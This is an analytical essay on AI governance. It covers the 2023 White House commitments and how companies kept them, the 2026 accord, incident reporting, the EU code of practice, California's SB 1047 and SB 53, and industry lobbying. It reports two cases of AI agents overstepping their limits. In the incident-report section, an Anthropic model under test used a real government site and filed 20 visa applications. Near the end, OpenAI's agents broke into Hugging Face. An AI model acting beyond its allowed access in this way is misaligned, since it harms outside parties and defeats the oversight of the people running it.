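| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | State legislators | Companies and campaigners | Yes | Independent auditors, every year | Untested | No audit publicly known |

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises included letting people inside and outside the company test its models for dangers, publishing what the models could and couldn't do, and protecting the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept these promises.

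In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for themselves whether companies had kept the eight promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point if its public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

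The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Companies did well where a promise cost them little. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also a way of advertising them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared unpublished safety information with the government, and no company could show that it supported efforts to help citizens understand the technology. Eleven companies offered no public evidence that they protected their weights. (The paper gives the average score for this promise as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit only the lower figure.)

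A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company might protect its model weights well without publishing how. Some high scores are also misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, in many cases because they didn't make any. The researchers also couldn't tell which companies had changed their behaviour because of the promises and which would have acted the same way anyway.

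The scores offer a rough test of the buy-in claim, because the first seven companies negotiated with the White House, while the next eight joined a text that was largely finished. The first seven averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, as we would expect if people keep rules they helped make. But six of the first seven were also among the biggest AI developers, with the most staff to write safety documents. The other, Inflection, was much smaller and scored 37%, no better than several companies that joined later. Company size therefore seems to explain the scores better than participation in the negotiations does.

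At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a stricter promise to the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set out the level of risk it considered intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. METR later counted 12 companies that had published a framework, some of them late.

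Each company chose its own limit and could change it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and in doing so seemed to move away from its Seoul promise as well. Neither government could enforce that promise.

### The accord of September 2026

Trump and six companies signed the next White House agreement on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Microsoft, which builds its own models, did not sign.

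The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous skills and for attempts to get into systems they shouldn't. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

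*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump's description of the arrangement: "They're going to be policing each other." The accord gives no lab a right to inspect another, whereas the nuclear companies in INPO do police each other. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement also names no common auditor or single method of testing, and leaves the companies to work out standards together.

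Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. These gaps could make the audits nearly worthless, because a firm could help design a lab's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its report. Desai's company sells AI audits, so she would benefit from strict rules on who may do them, but that doesn't make her reading of the accord wrong.

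CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies and the White House set some dates on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by the same day. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. Fixed dates are still an improvement on 2023, because outsiders can at least ask whether a company has hired an auditor yet.

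Few people outside the largest AI companies had a chance to influence the US government's rulebook for advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in August at which those companies discussed how to regulate the models. The government kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller labs. Secrecy makes the rules harder to enforce as well as to accept, because people who haven't read a rule can't report breaches of it.

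### A demand for incident reports

Five days after the signing, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) The group soon had to deal with an incident involving an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form during testing. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

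The Force responded that all AI companies must report such incidents at once and repair any harm. VandeHei and Allen quote its warning that the process "is not optional". But Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the statement mentioned no penalty or means of enforcement. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton was still only considering mandatory reporting a week later, which suggests that the demand did not yet have much legal force. Hoefer reports that three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Anthropic had come forward before the demand, so its case can't show how a less willing lab would react.

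In November the Force changed its approach. It urged government agencies to limit companies' liability for security incidents for 12 months so that companies would report more of them, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official.

This idea has some merit, because a company that expects punishment has a reason to hide what happened. Short and Toffel's finding about promises made under threat is consistent with this. The danger is that agencies would detect more incidents but stop penalizing companies for them. Agencies could avoid this by protecting only companies that report quickly and treating hidden incidents more harshly. In American aviation, pilots can similarly avoid certain penalties by promptly reporting an unintentional violation.

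Weaker liability matters more because the government has few other ways to act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, and that experts doubt existing American law covers AI agents that act on their own. The Justice Department has formed a task force to coordinate AI cases. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's purpose as protecting American AI from misuse, for instance by foreign states and fraudsters, which is different from making labs follow safety rules.

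The Force has a narrow membership but a broad group to consult. Crowell & Moring list consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The Force has 120 days to report to the president, who can ignore any of this advice.

Its vice chair, Emil Michael, has defended having a small group do the drafting. He said that without a clear framework "535 legislators" might write rules that could kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Members of Congress may know less about AI than a small group of officials, but Congress is the body that can create lasting penalties, so avoiding it means giving up most of the enforcement.

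### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts, mostly academics, chaired the groups that drafted the code. About 1,000 people took part, including company staff, researchers, campaigners, copyright holders and officials from member states. They commented on three drafts between the first meeting in September 2024 and publication in July 2025.

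Participation was broad but shallow, because the participants advised and the chairs decided what to write. Access was also unequal. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers got their own workshops with the chairs. Most other participants could do little in the large online meetings except submit questions and vote for the ones they liked. The Act makes a similar distinction, letting officials invite model developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while campaigners and academics may "support" the process.

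There is a decent argument for giving developers privileged access, since they know which tests are feasible and will have to run them. But their access also shows that a process can favor some participants even when it would rate as very broad by the number included.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. As a leading developer, Meta had ample opportunity to influence the text, but being consulted was not enough to make it accept the result.

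Meta had rejected detailed rules from a broad process, but a year later it signed the White House accord, a vague one-page document written by a narrow group. It probably did so because the accord required less. Companies, at least, seem to decide whether to accept a rule more by how much it requires of them than by how many people wrote it.

Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. Signing is one way for a company to show that it complies, and companies that don't sign have to show it by other means. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No fine is publicly known from the first four months, so the Commission hasn't yet shown how it will use these powers.

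### California and Illinois

California's first attempt at an AI safety law was stricter than its second. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 with the support of several campaign groups, including one concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The bill required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and to hire outside auditors to check their safety procedures every year. The penalty for a first serious violation could reach 10% of what the company had spent on computing power to train the model.

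OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported it, but none of them had the power to decide whether it became law. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

Newsom then asked three academics to lead an expert group on the subject. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who ran a think tank. The group published a draft, took public comments and finished its report in June 2025. It recommended more openness, incident reports, whistleblower protection and checks by outsiders.

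Wiener drew on the report when he wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects some whistleblowers.

SB 53 makes it illegal for a lab to break its own framework. The lab still writes the rules more or less alone, but the attorney general can sue if it ignores them. This is one of the clearest examples of a rule with broad participation at one stage but not at another. The law's weakness is that a lab can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic again dropped its pledge to pause, the law would only require it to explain the change.

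The penalty is also small. A lab with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation, about every 13 minutes. Under the European rule, the same lab could owe $1.2 billion. If skipping a test lets a lab release a model a week earlier, only the European fine comes close to removing the profit. (A lawsuit and the publicity it brings might still worry a company more than the fine does. California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach may show whether this is true.)

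Three laws of 2026 concern the outside checks that SB 53 left out:

- Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits every year.
- California's AB 1405 deals with the auditors. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, designed it to make them register with the state, which addresses part of the problem that Desai sees in the accord.
- California's SB 813 began as a plan by Senator Jerry McNerney for private expert bodies, approved by the state, to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits, but legislators changed the bill several times.

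State officials can already enforce SB 53. New California laws normally take effect the January after the governor signs them, so the two 2026 laws are still untested.

Congress could override all of these laws. The White House proposed this in a 2026 policy framework that would also create no new regulator, according to a machine-generated summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) from AGORA, a database of AI rules. Congress had not adopted the framework when AGORA collected the text in July.

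### Cases that separate breadth from legal force

Most of the broadly made rules in the table are legally enforceable, and most of the narrowly made ones are not. Legislatures hold hearings and can also create fines, so broad participation and legal penalties tend to occur together. If labs comply better with the AI Act than with the accord, that could be because more people helped write the Act or because the Commission can fine labs that break it.

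In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six ways of governing AI by standards from political theory, such as whether an independent body can impose consequences. He faces a similar difficulty because the weakest institutions in his sample oversee the most capable AI, and he acknowledges that he can't separate the two factors. The most useful cases here are rules that had either broad participation or legal force, but not both.

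In January 2024 the US government introduced a binding rule written by a narrow group. President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) explains that the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents some control over private industry. Industry groups objected that the rule would slow innovation, but developers had to comply. The department would not reveal which companies the rule covered.

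Biden created this rule by order, without a vote in Congress, and it had more force than anything the companies had promised voluntarily. Trump could cancel the order just as easily, and did so on his first day in office in January 2025. The voluntary promises of 2023, as Wang and colleagues point out, were never withdrawn. A law would have lasted longer because Congress would have had to repeal it. In this case, a rule's survival depends on how many people must agree to abolish it, as Tsebelis's theory predicts, and very little on how many people its writers consulted.

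The US standards agency NIST spent 18 months on its AI Risk Management Framework, received comments from more than 240 organisations and published the result in January 2023. The framework is voluntary. The wide consultation may have made it more sensible and more popular, but it didn't give anyone the power to punish a company for ignoring it.

AI medical devices offer a comparison from outside the labs. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide which devices companies may sell. Outside advisers meet in public but don't make the decision. Rost rates the FDA as strong on accountability because it can order recalls and withdraw a product's approval. He rates its legitimacy one step lower, as adequate. These are one person's judgements, but they fit the view that a fairly small body can enforce rules well if it has legal power and has to show its evidence.

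In these cases, legal power made rules enforceable even when few people had written them, while adding people to the drafting did little to make a rule enforceable. Broad participation could still matter earlier, because legislators may need wide support before they grant that power, but SB 1047 had wide support and failed.

### Industry influence on the rules

The people with the strongest interest in weak rules also help write them. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how this works in the United States. They conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

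The most common answer, given in 15 of the 17 interviews, was that companies influence which questions policymakers consider. For example, companies argue that regulation would help China win an AI race, or they publish their own safety policies as a model for future laws. Some experts saw the 2023 White House commitments as an example of this influence. Ordinary lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence through universities in 10, and control over information in 9.

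One congressional aide compared arguing with companies about technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The companies know far more, so an official who argues on their terms will usually lose. Focusing on technical details also pushes other people out of the discussion, since a campaigner can have a view on how much risk is acceptable but may have nothing to add on how to score a test.

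Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the opposite worry, that large companies would support heavy regulation to keep out small competitors. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it leads to a result against the public interest, but the experts named 14 different goals that regulation should serve. With so little agreement on the public interest, people will often disagree about whether capture has happened.

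The study predates the accord, SB 53 and the Super Intelligence Force, so its conclusion about capture may be outdated. Its description of the methods is less dated. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, a day after a presidential order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. This is not improper, but few unions or consumer groups could have a detailed proposal ready and meet congressional leaders in the same week.

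But the companies don't all want the same thing. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public proposals of five developers. The table shows what each developer proposes to do about the release of a dangerous model.

| Company | Proposal on releases |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test a model and block its release |
| Microsoft (in 2023) | A new regulator would license models |
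| OpenAI | A government centre would test models; the proposal doesn't address whether it could stop them |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises |
| Meta | No review before release; companies would share partly trained models with the government |

Saying that companies simply captured American policy leaves open which company did it. The accord is closest to the less demanding proposals, since it lets nobody outside the company block a release. Anthropic signed it while asking for something much stricter, but a company can safely ask for a strict law that it doesn't expect to pass. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less keen in private.

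Including a broad range of groups in drafting only partly remedies industry's dominance. About 85% of the people who lobbied on AI in Washington in 2023 worked for industry, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Industry also accounted for 77% of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered that year. Olson's argument about small groups predicts this imbalance.

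People also move between advising governments and working for labs. Cuéllar had helped lead California's expert group before he joined Anthropic's trust and then its management. The group's advice did not favour the industry, and he took the management job more than a year after the group reported. But there are so few recognised experts on AI policy that the people who advise a government this year may well work for a lab next year. Including more kinds of people reduces this problem only if some of them don't want to work for a lab.

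### Does broad drafting weaken the rules?

California's experience seems to support the objection that drafting by many people leads to weak compromises. SB 1047 required yearly audits and allowed penalties of up to $100 million for a model with $1 billion in computing costs. SB 53, which followed the expert group, the public comments and another round in the legislature, required no audits and capped penalties at $1 million.

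But the order of events suggests that the law was weakened mostly by people with the power to block it, and there is little sign that the public comments caused the weakening. The legislature had already passed the strict bill when one governor vetoed it, and the expert group he appointed recommended outside checks. Wiener's new bill included audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote, while companies were lobbying against the bill's stricter parts. Illinois has since passed a law with yearly audits.

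The texts written by a narrow group are hardly stricter than those with broader participation. Wang and colleagues found the 2023 American promises so vague that they had to create their own criteria for judging whether companies had kept them, and the accord gives little detail on what makes an auditor independent. The safety chapter of the European code runs to about 40 pages and sets out when a company must bring in independent evaluators, though it allows exceptions. The companies had to agree to every word of the American promises, so it isn't surprising that those promises require so little.

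Whether extra participants weaken a text therefore depends on whether they have a veto. Suppose 20 groups each have a 10% chance of objecting to any given clause, independently of one another. If any one group can strike out a clause, about 12% of clauses survive. If the groups advise and a few chairs decide, as in Europe, a clause can survive even when several groups object to it.

A stronger objection to the European approach is that it was slow. The code appeared more than two months after its legal deadline, and the Commission couldn't fine anyone until more than a year after that. During that wait, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The White House accord was much quicker, but it still came two months after the break-in, and it would not have given anyone outside OpenAI the power to stop the test.
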